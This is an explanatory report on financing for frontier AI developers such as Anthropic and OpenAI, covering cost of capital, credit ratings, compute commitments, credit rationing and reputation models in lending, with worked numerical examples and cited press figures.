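# How frontier AI developers raise money, and why a short financial record makes it cost more

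## What is the cost of capital, and how much money do AI developers need?

The cost of capital is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require for supplying money to a company. It matters little to most software firms, because writing software takes few machines. AI developers, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that train the most capable AI models, need huge numbers of specialised chips. They have signed contracts for computing worth many times their yearly sales, well before they know how many customers will pay for it. In the meantime they need money from lenders and shareholders, so the cost of capital matters far more to them.

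### Debt and equity

The two basic ways for a company to raise money from outsiders are to borrow, which creates debt, and to sell shares in itself, which is equity. A lender gets a contractual right to interest every year and the original sum back on a fixed date. If the company misses a payment, it is in default and the lender can go to court. Shareholders are promised no payments. They get votes and a claim on whatever remains, however much or little that is, after the company has paid everyone else.

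Suppose a company raises $100 million. A senior lender, who is repaid first, provides $30 million. A junior lender, who is repaid next, provides $10 million, and shareholders provide the other $60 million. If the business fails and its assets sell for $35 million, the senior lender recovers all $30 million, the junior lender recovers $5 million, and the shareholders lose everything. If the business succeeds and is worth $300 million, the lenders still get only their $40 million plus interest, and the shareholders own the remaining $260 million minus that interest.

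Lenders care mostly about how likely the company is to fail and how much they could recover if it did, because they don't earn more if it does very well. Even a lender facing no risk would want some interest, since the same money could earn interest in government bonds. The spread is the interest a borrower pays above the government bond yield, and most of it compensates the lender for the chance of loss.

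Shareholders are paid last, after lenders, and usually require a higher return. No contract states that return, so the cost of equity is easy to overlook, but it affects the share price. An investor who expects a share to be worth $115 in a year and requires a 15% return will pay $100 for it today. An investor who requires 25% will pay only $92, so the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount.

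### The weighted average

To get one number for the whole company, analysts average the two costs according to how much of each kind of money it uses. The result is the weighted average cost of capital, or WACC:

WACC = (E ÷ V) × rE + (D ÷ V) × rD × (1 − t)

E is the value of the equity, D is the value of the debt, and V is their sum. Shareholders require a return of rE, the interest rate on the debt is rD, and the tax rate is t. The formula includes the tax rate because companies can usually deduct interest from their taxable profit, so the state in effect bears part of the interest cost.

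The invented company has $60 million of equity and $40 million of debt. Suppose its shareholders require 15%, its lenders charge 8% on average, and the tax rate is 25%. Equity contributes 0.6 × 15% = 9% and debt contributes 0.4 × 8% × 0.75 = 2.4%, so the WACC is 11.4%. The company therefore has to earn more than about $11.4 million a year on its $100 million to leave its investors better off than an equally risky alternative would.

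A company gets the tax saving only if it has profits to tax. A company that makes losses gets no deduction this year, though it may get one later if it becomes profitable. Without the deduction, the same calculation gives a cost of capital of 12.2%, which is closer to what an AI developer faces today.

The company can't keep lowering its cost of capital by replacing equity at 15% with debt at 8%, because both rates rise as it borrows more. With $90 million of debt and $10 million of equity, a small loss would wipe out the shareholders and start to reduce what lenders could recover, so both groups would require a higher return. A young company with uncertain income can borrow less before this happens.

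### Ratings, collateral and promises to buy

Most bond buyers rely on credit rating agencies instead of investigating every borrower themselves. The agencies, chiefly S&P Global Ratings, Moody's and Fitch, grade how likely a borrower is to pay in full and on time.

| S&P and Fitch | Moody's | What the grade means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAA, AA, A | Aaa, Aa, A | Investment grade, strong |
| BBB | Baa | Investment grade, lowest band |
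| BB, B | Ba, B | Speculative grade, also called high yield or junk |
| CCC and lower | Caa and lower | Speculative grade, with default a live possibility or already a fact |

Agencies split most of these bands into three notches, with plus and minus signs at S&P and Fitch and the numbers 1 to 3 at Moody's. The lowest investment-grade rating is BBB-, or Baa3 at Moody's, and anything below that is junk. Falling below this line matters a good deal, even though one notch is a small difference in credit quality, because many insurers, pension funds and bond funds have rules that limit their holdings of junk debt. A junk-rated borrower therefore has fewer possible lenders. Bond investors expect Anthropic to be rated junk, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in International Business Times' *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (2026).

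A borrower can get better terms by offering security, or collateral, which is a particular asset that the lender may seize and sell after a default. How much this helps depends on how much the asset would sell for. Buildings hold their value fairly well, while AI chips have a short and volatile price history. Vested Finance's *OpenAI has reportedly taken on $0 debt* gives rental rates for Nvidia's H100 chip of nearly $8 an hour in early 2024, about $1.70 in late 2025 and about $2.35 in March 2026. These rates are based on limited observations, but a lender who accepted such chips as security in 2024 would have had reason to worry about their value over the next two years.

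A company can also commit to large future payments without borrowing. Under a lease, it agrees to pay for the use of someone else's building or equipment for a set period. Accounting rules generally require the company to record a lease longer than a year as a liability on its balance sheet once the lease begins. Under a purchase commitment, the company agrees to buy something in future years, such as computing capacity from a cloud provider. That commitment normally appears only in the notes to the accounts until the supplier delivers.

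OpenAI is an extreme example of a company whose debt understates its financial commitments. On 31 March 2026 it had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities, but about $665 billion of purchase commitments, according to The Information's review of its financial statements, as reported in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). Its capital spending for the quarter was $46 million.

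A purchase commitment differs from a loan in that the buyer gets something for the money, and some contracts allow a way out. But a lender still has to consider what else the borrower must pay, because payments under a long contract with a cloud provider come out of the same cash as interest on the loan.

### What Anthropic earns and what it has promised

Anthropic is the easier of the two developers to examine, because it had to file its accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its amended filing of 2 November showed revenue of $16,956 million for July to September, up from $11,555 million in the previous quarter and about twelve times the $1,382 million of a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

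The operating result was a loss of $567 million, compared with a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and gains or losses on investments. The filing's quarterly tables cover only seven quarters, and the interim statements for the latest three are unaudited.

Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for its donation matching programme and $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts. Without the donation charges, the quarter would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The short-term computing, which is considerably more expensive than computing under Anthropic's multi-year contracts, was equal to almost 30% of the quarter's revenue. That expense does much to explain why developers sign long contracts. A multi-year contract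 lowers the price, but the developer gives up flexibility and takes on a bill it can't easily reduce.

Anthropic is not short of cash for now. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's first public filing of 26 October, Mowshowitz (2026) counted $141 billion raised over the company's life and $131 billion still on hand. Cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, at $3.9 billion. The net loss of about $80.7 billion in the same period came overwhelmingly from a non-cash accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares.

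The need for capital comes from the commitments. Anthropic's amendment of 10 November put its purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and the infrastructure around it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The filing gives three amounts by date, and simple division turns them into yearly averages:

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
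| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | about $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | about $30 billion |

Anthropic's contract commitments are largest from 2028 to 2030. They fall after that, probably only because Anthropic has not yet signed most of its contracts for the 2030s.

Other published totals differ largely because people counted at different times. The October filing left the total blank, so readers had to work one out from the contracts it described. Mowshowitz arrived at roughly $800 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, took a much lower figure from the same document. The amendment of 2 November gave Anthropic's own total of $895.4 billion, which included contracts signed after the end of September. One commitment, to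 Google's cloud business, had grown from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week. Eight days later the total had risen by another $5.5 billion.

About 24% of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments, or $213.8 billion, was subject to contractual conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The other $680 billion or so had no such conditions or rights, and under some agreements Anthropic may have to pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

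Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion a year. Its computing commitments for the twelve months from October 2026 are $70.7 billion. Revenue at the third-quarter rate would therefore fall slightly short of covering the computing Anthropic has already ordered, and would leave nothing for salaries.

That comparison is harsh in assuming that growth stops. Revenue rose by 47% between the second quarter and the third, and even a fraction of that pace would change the picture. But zero growth is a useful case because lenders worry about that sort of thing. From October 2026 to the end of 2030, flat revenue would bring in about $288 billion, against $451.6 billion of commitments. The gap of roughly $163 billion is larger than the $131 billion of cash in the first filing. With the proceeds of November's $81.3 billion share sale as well, Anthropic could just about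 cover the computing, leaving just under $50 billion for all its other costs over more than four years. That would be very tight, though perhaps less hopeless than it looks from the headline number.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic has fixed obligations to its suppliers, while its customers can leave at any time. Its revenue could therefore fall while those obligations remained. So far, customers have spent more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% in September, which means that customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. But that figure covers one very good year, so it is weak evidence of how the same customers would behave in a recession or after a rival released a better model.

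Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will produce, according to EconoTimes. If it buys too little, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, the revenue may not cover the bill. Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of the outcomes it considers possible. That should reassure a lender if the company's estimate of the 10th percentile is accurate, but the lender has only seven quarters of accounts to check it against.

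### What OpenAI earns and what it has promised

OpenAI is still a private company, so its financial figures reach the public through journalists who have seen its documents or spoken to people who have. The best figures come from the audited accounts for 2024 and 2025, which the technology writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified (Zitron, 2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*). *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) sets out the figures for the first quarter of 2026, which OpenAI gave to shareholders and The Information published. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) brings together The Wall Street Journal's figures for the second and third quarters, the latter from documents that the newspaper had seen.

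| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Outlet that obtained the loss figure | Audited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $8.78 billion | Zitron | Yes |
| 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion | Zitron | Yes |
| First quarter 2026 | $5.7 billion | $9.3 billion | The Information, via 龙 | No |
| Second quarter 2026 | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion, adjusted | Wall Street Journal, via Dina | No |
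| Third quarter 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion, adjusted | Wall Street Journal, via Dina | No |

The last two rows use adjusted figures. OpenAI's adjusted loss excludes the shares it gives to staff as pay, which came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including them brings the loss to $13.5 billion, the same figure that the Financial Times reported, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). The two loss figures reported for the quarter therefore don't conflict.

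Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so the gap between $17 billion and $10 billion might be narrower if both used the same rules. The difference in losses is too large for this accounting difference to explain. OpenAI lost well over a dollar for each dollar of revenue, while Anthropic lost about three cents.

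For a company in OpenAI's position, the most direct measure of need is cash burn, which is cash spent minus cash received. It can be much smaller than the operating loss because some costs, such as pay in shares, use no cash. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and ended March with more than $73 billion in cash and securities. It then expected to burn $25 billion in 2026. By December, people familiar with its finances put that figure at $45 billion, with another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). If those figures are right, and not counting any money raised since March, OpenAI would end 2026 with about $32 billion and run out in the autumn of 2027.

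OpenAI's commitments are harder to establish than Anthropic's. The figure of $665 billion comes from The Information, but sources disagree about its date. 龙 describes it as an estimate for the end of 2025, covering contracts with cloud providers that run to 2030, while Dina presents it alongside the balance sheet of 31 March 2026. In early December, Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) gave $750 billion through 2030. The older number deserves more weight because its origin is clearer, though it is probably out of date.

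Spread evenly over the five years to 2030, OpenAI's $665 billion of commitments would come to $133 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue times four is $40 billion. The company told investors that its annualised revenue had reached roughly $50 billion by the end of September, but even that would cover well under half of the yearly amount. This is only a rough guide to scale, because the payments are surely not spread evenly and are probably smaller in the early years. Still, Anthropic's revenue roughly matches its commitments for the coming year, while OpenAI's appears to fall far short.

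Press reports often confuse plans with commitments. OpenAI gave investors a target of about $600 billion for computing in February 2026, and a July presentation raised it to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). OpenAI can still cut these plans if money runs short. The July presentation also projected total cash burn of $278 billion, less than the company had forecast earlier. This is perhaps the closest figure to OpenAI's own estimate of how much it needs from savings and outside investors. If it had to raise the full amount, each extra percentage point on its cost of capital would add about $2.8 billion a year, nearly twice what it spent on general administration in 2025.

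## Why does a short financial record make borrowing expensive?

A lender never earns more than the agreed interest, however fast Anthropic grows, so it cares less than a shareholder about growth and more about how often similar companies fail. A venture capital fund can cover the losses from a dozen failures with one very large success, but a lender has to cover its losses on bad loans with the interest on good ones.

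### The break-even rate

Suppose a lender makes a one-year loan of $1 at an interest rate of y. The borrower defaults with probability p, in which case the lender loses a share L of the debt. The lender could instead earn a safe rate of b on a government bond.

With probability 1 − p the lender gets back 1 + y. With probability p it gets back only (1 + y)(1 − L). The average of the two is:

(1 − p)(1 + y) + p(1 + y)(1 − L) = (1 + y)(1 − pL)

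The lender does as well as it would with the government bond when this equals 1 + b:

(1 + y)(1 − pL) = 1 + b, so y = (1 + b) ÷ (1 − pL) − 1

With a safe rate of 4%, a 4% chance of default and a 60% loss in default, y is 1.04 ÷ 0.976 − 1, or about 6.6%. The spread is therefore 2.6 percentage points. The expected loss, pL, accounts for 2.4 points of that, and the rest covers the part of the interest that the lender also loses in a default.

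This is a minimum. Real lenders also have staff to pay, and they usually charge extra because defaults tend to cluster in recessions, when losses hurt most.

Only the product of p and L affects the rate. An 8% chance of losing 30% leads to the same rate as a 4% chance of losing 60%, so someone who sees only the rate can't tell whether the lender feared a high chance of default or a large loss.

### What a record adds

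Lenders have to estimate a company's chance of default from similar companies and from the company's own history, which takes years to accumulate.

Here is an invented example. A lender knows nothing about a new company except that companies of its kind default about 10% of the time each year. Statisticians can express this starting view as a Beta(1,9) distribution, which is equivalent to having already watched such companies for ten years in total and seen one default. The lender then adds what the borrower itself does. After n years with k defaults, the estimate is (1 + k) ÷ (10 + n). With the same safe rate and the same 60% loss as before, the break-even rate falls like this:

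| Years without a default | Estimated yearly chance of default | Break-even rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/10, or 10% | 10.6% |
| 1 | 1/11, or 9.1% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 1/15, or 6.7% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 1/20, or 5% | 7.2% |
| 20 | 1/30, or 3.3% | 6.1% |
| 30 | 1/40, or 2.5% | 5.6% |

These numbers only illustrate the method. The rate falls most in the early years, by 2.3 points in the first five and about half a point in the last ten. One default in the fifth year would raise the estimate to 2/15 and the rate to 13.0%, which is more than the company paid when it was new.

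The 10.6% rate is the fair price for an average company of that kind, rather than a penalty for being unknown. A new company pays it because the lender has no other information to judge it by. If the company's true chance of default is only 2.5%, it overpays by about five points, while a company with a true chance of 20% pays less than its risk warrants.

A short record makes borrowing expensive only if the lender has reason to think that many similar companies are bad risks. Suppose the lender had started from a 1% chance of default and held that view as firmly as if it were based on 100 years of observation. A new borrower would then pay 4.6% interest, and 30 years without a default would lower the rate only to 4.5%.

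The method also assumes that the chance of default stays the same from year to year. It fails if the business changes faster than the record accumulates. Anthropic has grown so quickly that its accounts for 2025 describe a much smaller company with much smaller bills. If a lender counts only the latest three years, its estimate never falls below 1/13, nor its rate below 9.0%, however old the borrower gets.

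A company without debt can also get older without building a repayment record. OpenAI had no debt at the end of March 2026.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) applies this reasoning to Anthropic. The company's revenue has grown extremely quickly, but lenders have little evidence of how it would cope with changes in technology, competition or regulation, so they would ordinarily ask for a higher return.

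### Why lenders refuse loans instead of charging more

A lender can't always make up for risk by charging more, because a higher interest rate can itself make default more likely. *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981) gives two reasons for this.

One reason is the mix of companies that apply for loans. Suppose some companies want $100 for a project that will certainly return $120, while others want it for a project that is equally likely to return $40 or $200. Both projects return $120 on average. At 8% interest, the lender collects $108 from the certain project but only $74 on average from the gamble, which repays either $108 or $40. The owner of the gamble keeps $46 on average, compared with $12 for the owner of the certain project.

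If the lender raises its rate above 20%, applicants with the certain project stop applying because it no longer makes them money, but the gamblers stay. Suppose four in five applicants had the certain project. The lender would collect an average of $112 per loan at 20% and about $80 at 21%. To get back to $112, it would have to charge the gamblers 84%. This is possible in theory, and Stiglitz and Weiss allow for markets in which some borrowers get the lower rate and the rest pay a much higher one.

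The other reason is that a higher interest rate can change what borrowers do with the money. Suppose an owner can choose between the certain $120 and a gamble that pays $128 or nothing with equal chances, an average of $64. At 10% interest, the owner keeps $10 from the certain project and $9 on average from the gamble, so the certain project is better for the owner. At 15%, the owner keeps $5 from the certain project and $6.50 on average from the gamble. The extra five points lead the owner to choose the gamble, and the lender collects $57.50 on average instead of $110.

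Beyond some point, then, a higher rate earns the lender less. Stiglitz and Weiss showed that lenders may do best to stop raising the rate there and turn some applicants away, even those who offer to pay more. They call this credit rationing. A bank may lend to one company and refuse another that looks identical, or a group of companies may be unable to borrow at any rate until lenders have more money to lend.

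Lenders can shut out a group of borrowers even if its investments are the best available. Lenders care about the part of the return they receive, so a company whose investments are excellent on average but very uncertain can lose out to one with lower but more certain returns. Stiglitz and Weiss were not writing about a particular industry, but their argument fits a company developing a new technology fairly well.

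Asking for more collateral doesn't always help the lender either. In one of their examples, the borrowers who can put up the most collateral are wealthier and more willing to take risks. Past a certain point, asking for more drives away cautious, less wealthy borrowers and leaves the lender worse off.

Companies can also raise money by selling shares. Stiglitz (1995), in *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing*, acknowledges work by Cho and by DeMeza and Webb in which credit rationing disappears from the 1981 model if entrepreneurs sell shares instead of borrowing. But models with other assumptions have rationing in share markets too. Owners usually know more about the company than buyers do, so buyers may wonder why the owners want to sell.

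AI developers have sold a great many shares, so credit rationing probably leads them to raise money in other ways rather than go without it.

Selling shares makes particular sense for companies that spend mainly on research. Money spent on salaries, electricity and rented computing leaves little for a lender to seize if the company can't repay. The results are also uncertain, and much of the expected return comes from a small chance of great success, which would benefit shareholders but not lenders. A convertible note is a compromise that lets the lender share in a success by converting the debt into shares, so the lender can accept less interest in the meantime.

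### How a borrower builds a reputation

Stiglitz and Weiss mostly considered one loan at a time. *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* (Diamond, 1989) examines what happens when companies borrow repeatedly and each new lender can see only whether they have defaulted before.

In Diamond's model, some borrowers have only safe projects, some have only risky and unprofitable ones, and some can choose between the two. Lenders can't tell them apart at first, so all of them pay the same rate. Each year some of the risky borrowers default, and lenders cut them off. The borrowers who remain are safer on average, so lenders charge them less.

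Suppose half of borrowers are safe and the other half have a 20% chance of defaulting each year, leaving aside the few who can choose which to be. As in Diamond's model, lenders recover nothing from a default. If the risk-free rate is 4%, all new borrowers pay 15.6%. Those who haven't defaulted pay 9.4% after five years and 6.1% after ten. A safe borrower's risk doesn't change over that time, but its rate falls because most of the risky borrowers that lenders couldn't distinguish from it have defaulted.

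Such a market might never get started. If safe projects return only 12%, no safe borrower can afford to pay 15.6%, and lenders won't lend to anyone. Safe borrowers could easily have paid the 6.1% rate they would eventually have been charged.

For borrowers who can choose between projects, a good reputation brings cheap loans in future, and a default destroys it. The owner who preferred the terrible gamble at 15% interest would again do better with the certain project if a default also cost more than $3 of future profit. But a new borrower pays high rates, which make the gamble more attractive, and must wait years for its reputation to become worth much. In Diamond's model, such a borrower may gamble while it is young and become careful only if it survives. A short record can therefore make borrowing expensive both because lenders know less about the borrower and because the borrower may actually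 behave worse.

Neither problem arises if nearly all new borrowers are good. The rate then starts close to the safe rate and stays there. *Reputation acquisition in imperfect financial markets* (Asano, 2016) extends the model and finds that reputation can later stop restraining borrowers, as interest rates fall and they become able to promise lenders more of their future income.

The model fits AI developers poorly in at least one respect. Diamond assumes that outsiders can't see a borrower's profits and therefore rules out share sales, but neither assumption holds for Anthropic.

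A later paper, *Monitoring and Reputation* (Diamond, 1991), models lenders that can pay to check what a borrower is doing. In its model, new borrowers tend to start with loans from banks, which check on them, and move to bonds, whose holders don't, once they have a good record. The cost of checking adds to the interest rate. Checking also has little effect on the behaviour of the weakest borrowers, who have little reputation to lose if a lender catches them taking risks. Lenders can still use it to decide whom to refuse, and they turn many new borrowers away.

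### What firms with longer records have paid

Much of the evidence comes from one survey of small American firms. The Federal Reserve and the Small Business Administration interviewed about 3,400 businesses in 1988 and 1989, all with fewer than 500 employees. The median firm had assets of $130,000, and almost a fifth were hotels or restaurants.

Petersen and Rajan (1994), in *The Effect of Credit Market Competition on Lending Relationships*, examined the most recent loan of 1,277 of these firms. They adjusted for the firm's size and industry, the collateral, the type of lender and the general level of interest rates. A ten-year-old firm's interest rate was 1.67 percentage points lower than a new firm's where banks competed strongly, but 0.36 points lower where a few banks dominated.

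New firms paid about 1.3 percentage points less interest where a few banks dominated than they did elsewhere, and they were more likely to get loans. In those markets, 65% of firms up to four years old had debt from financial institutions, compared with 48% where competition was strong. Among firms older than ten years, the share was about 61% regardless of competition.

Petersen and Rajan's explanation starts from the lender's limited share in a firm's success. A bank with many competitors has to break even on each loan. It can't lend cheaply to a young firm and make up for it later, because a firm that does well will move to a cheaper bank. A bank with few competitors can wait to recover the money, so in effect it owns a small share of the firm's future profits.

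The study compared firms of different ages at one time instead of following the same firms as they aged. Part of the fall in rates therefore comes from weak firms disappearing before they grow old. Diamond's model includes this effect, so it isn't a mistake, but it means a given firm shouldn't expect its rate to drop by 1.67 points just because ten years have passed. Petersen and Rajan also considered whether weak firms had failed faster where banks competed strongly, which could have produced the difference between the two kinds of place. They found no evidence of this, though they didn't rule it out.

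*Lines of Credit and Relationship Lending in Small Firm Finance* (Berger and Udell, 1994) used the same survey but looked only at lines of credit, which let a firm borrow as needed up to a limit. A firm with ten more years in business, all with the same bank, paid a rate about 0.4 percentage points lower. About half of that difference came from the firm's age, which anyone can observe, and half from the length of the relationship, which gives the bank private information. The extra ten years also lowered the chance that the firm had to pledge collateral by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 53%.

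The results on lending relationships conflict. *The Benefits of Lending Relationships* (Petersen and Rajan, 1994), which used the same survey, found that close ties to a lender mainly made credit easier to get and had smaller effects on its price. According to Berger and Udell, it found no statistical link between the length of the relationship and the interest rate. They think this is because it included loans such as mortgages and car loans, for which the bank's knowledge of the borrower matters less. Brick and Palia (2007) describe the evidence on relationship length as mixed, both in the United States and abroad.

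The effect of age isn't entirely certain either. *Determinants of Bank Loan Pricing* reports that only two of the 22 variables in Berger and Udell's 1995 study were statistically significant at the 5% level. These were the firm's legal form and the length of its relationship with the lender. Age was not significant, and the best regression explained less than 10% of the variation in rates.

Before the American Civil War, private banks issued their own paper money, which was a debt they had to redeem on demand. *Reputation Formation in Early Bank Debt Markets* reports that people accepted new banks' notes only at an extra discount, which shrank for banks that survived and showed they could redeem their notes. People also learned to judge new banks more precisely as the telegraph and the railway spread.

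Together, these studies are decent evidence that a longer record lowers the cost of borrowing, but the effects they measure are modest. In the invented table, the rate falls by 3.4 points in the first ten years, twice the largest estimate here and more than eight times the smallest. The true effect may be somewhat larger than these estimates, because a firm that couldn't get a loan has no interest rate to measure.

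### From small firms to a company worth over a trillion dollars

A company that has promised to spend $900 billion on computing is very different from a restaurant with $130,000 of assets, but Petersen and Rajan argued that the forces behind their findings are not limited to small firms. A large company can turn to the bond and stock markets as well as other banks. A lender that helps it early on therefore has even less chance of keeping its business later, and even more reason to ask for a full return from the start.

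Other differences make a short record less of a problem. A large public company has to publish detailed accounts, and thousands of investors study them. A lender can probably learn more from one year of Anthropic's accounts than from one year of a restaurant's, much as noteholders learned more once they had the telegraph.

The harder problem is finding similar companies on which to base the first estimate. A bank can count how many of thousands of restaurants failed, but nobody has a sample of AI developers with commitments of this size, so any initial estimate of their chance of default is close to a guess. A lender should therefore revise it faster as evidence comes in. If the lender started from the same 10% but gave that estimate half as much weight, its estimate would fall to 5% after five years without a default, instead of 6.7%.

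Loan size matters too. A bank with a thousand small loans can predict its total losses fairly well, and a single default has little effect on them. A fund that lends billions of dollars to one developer lacks this protection, so it may want a higher return even if it thinks default is unlikely. The surveys of small firms can't be used to measure this effect.

A short financial record seems likely to raise an AI developer's cost of borrowing, but the estimates from small firms are little help in working out by how much.

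### Four different problems

A young company may pay a high interest rate for reasons other than its age, which is the explanation people often give. Young companies also tend to lose money, use new technology and own little that a lender could sell. These problems are separate from age, and an older company can have any of them.

| Problem | What it does to the break-even rate | Would ten more years help? | A company with mainly this problem |
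| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short history | The lender can't tell if p is high or low, so it uses an average | Yes, if the business stays much the same | A newly independent water utility |
| Lack of profit | p is high, and the lender can see that it is | Only if the company starts making money | An old airline that loses money in most years |
| Technological uncertainty | p could rise suddenly, whatever happened in the past | Not much, until the technology settles down | A profitable maker of photographic film in the 1990s |
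| Weak collateral | L is high | No | A long-established advertising agency |

A longer financial record can make an unprofitable company look worse to lenders. OpenAI and Anthropic both have short records, but OpenAI loses far more per dollar of revenue, so a lender that charged OpenAI more than Anthropic today would probably do so because of those losses. If OpenAI keeps losing money at that rate, lenders in 2029 will have three more years of accounts and a stronger reason to refuse to lend.

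Technological uncertainty is different from a short history, though the two are easy to confuse because both leave a lender without evidence about the future. Eastman Kodak had more than a century of history when digital cameras destroyed most of its film business, but a lender could not have used that history to predict when this would happen. Epoch AI combines the two when it explains why lenders would charge Anthropic more. Anthropic will have a longer record in ten years, but it may still face a rival with a better model.

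Collateral lowers L, the lender's expected loss in a default, so it can make up for a short history without giving the lender any new information about the borrower. In the invented example, a new company with a 10% chance of default pays 10.6% if the lender expects to lose 60% in a default. If better collateral or a guarantee from a stronger company cuts that loss to 30%, the rate drops to 7.2%, the same rate the company would have paid after ten years without a default.

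## How do rating agencies and lenders assess an AI developer?

By early December 2026, none of the three large rating agencies appeared to have published a rating of Anthropic or OpenAI. But all three publish their methods, so a reader can apply them to Anthropic and estimate its rating.

### How an agency builds a rating

S&P's method for rating companies begins with two scores and a table that combines them. The business risk score reflects how secure the company's profits are, given its industry, competitors, size and range of products. It runs from "excellent" to "vulnerable". The financial risk score is based on the company's debt relative to its cash flow and runs from "minimal" to "highly leveraged".

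Rating agencies and lenders usually measure earnings by EBITDA, or earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Depreciation and amortisation are accounting charges that spread the cost of a long-lasting asset over its useful life. EBITDA roughly measures the cash a business produces before it pays interest and taxes or buys new equipment. Free cash flow is what remains after those payments.

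The ratio of debt to EBITDA and free cash flow can give very different impressions of the same company. Suppose a company has annual EBITDA of $10 billion, pays $1 billion of interest and $1 billion of tax, and spends $12 billion on new equipment. If it owes $25 billion, its debt is 2.5 times EBITDA, which S&P treats as middling. But its free cash flow is minus $4 billion, so it has to find another $4 billion every year.

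This is the part of S&P's table that matters most for a company near the investment-grade line, with the standard ranges for debt divided by EBITDA:

| Business risk | Minimal financial risk (below 1.5) | Modest (1.5 to 2) | Intermediate (2 to 3) | Significant (3 to 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfactory | A or A- | BBB+ | BBB or BBB- | BBB- or BB+ |
| Fair | BBB or BBB- | BBB- | BB+ | BB |
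| Weak | BB+ | BB+ | BB | BB- |

A company with a weak business starts at BB+ at best, even if it owes almost nothing.

Analysts then adjust the starting point, usually by a notch or so, for factors such as management, financial policy and how the company compares with similar ones. Poor liquidity can lower the rating by more. S&P divides the cash a company has or expects to receive over the next year by the cash it has to pay out, and generally looks for a ratio of at least 1.2. A company that falls short can't normally get a rating above BB+.

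Moody's has a scorecard for each industry, with fixed weights for factors such as size, profitability, debt and financial policy. Fitch compares a company with its rated competitors on similar factors. All three agencies leave the final decision to a committee, which can depart from the formula.

Fitch's view of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, gives an idea of what such a committee looks for. In May 2025 Fitch rated CoreWeave BB- with a positive outlook, meaning an upgrade was more likely than a downgrade. Its reasons included that CoreWeave had stable, recurring revenue and bought equipment only after signing contracts, according to Investing.com's *Fitch awards first-time ’BB-’ rating to CoreWeave, $1.5 billion senior notes included* (2025). Anthropic orders computing years ahead, while its customers can leave at any time, so the same reasoning would count against it.

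### How leases and purchase commitments count

S&P and Moody's add lease liabilities to a company's debt. Fitch does this mainly in industries that lease heavily, such as airlines, and treats lease payments as an operating expense in other industries.

Suppose the company with $25 billion of debt also has an eight-year lease that costs $6 billion a year, and its EBITDA is $10 billion after the lease payment. At 7% interest, the remaining lease payments are worth about $36 billion today, so its adjusted debt is $61 billion. S&P also adds the $6 billion back to EBITDA, because it treats the payment as debt service. The ratio of debt to EBITDA rises from 2.5 to 61 ÷ 16, or 3.8. If the company's business risk is fair, its starting point drops from BB+ to BB.

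The standard formulas leave out leases that haven't begun and most purchase commitments. Analysts include these in the liquidity test and, as unavoidable spending, in their forecasts. Analysts can also treat a contract as debt, for example if the company has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

Assessing Anthropic requires a lot of judgement. Its commitments under leases that had not yet begun rose from about $50 billion in December 2025 to $321 billion at the end of June 2026, according to *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级”* (董, 2026), an account of Bloomberg's reporting. Rating agencies will count those leases as debt as the data centres open.

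### What the method gives for Anthropic

Anthropic has very little ordinary debt. At the end of June it owed Amazon $6.2 billion under convertible notes. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* that the notes convert into shares worth about $152.8 billion at November's offer price of $83. Amazon therefore has a strong reason to take shares instead of cash. Anthropic's financial risk today is about as low as the scale allows.

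Business risk is much harder to score, and a short history matters most here. S&P prefers at least seven years of annual figures to measure how much profits fluctuate. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a ChatGPT-written analysis of the company's filing. The company took in slightly more in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. Because it hasn't yet had a bad year, nobody can tell from these figures how its profits would hold up in one.

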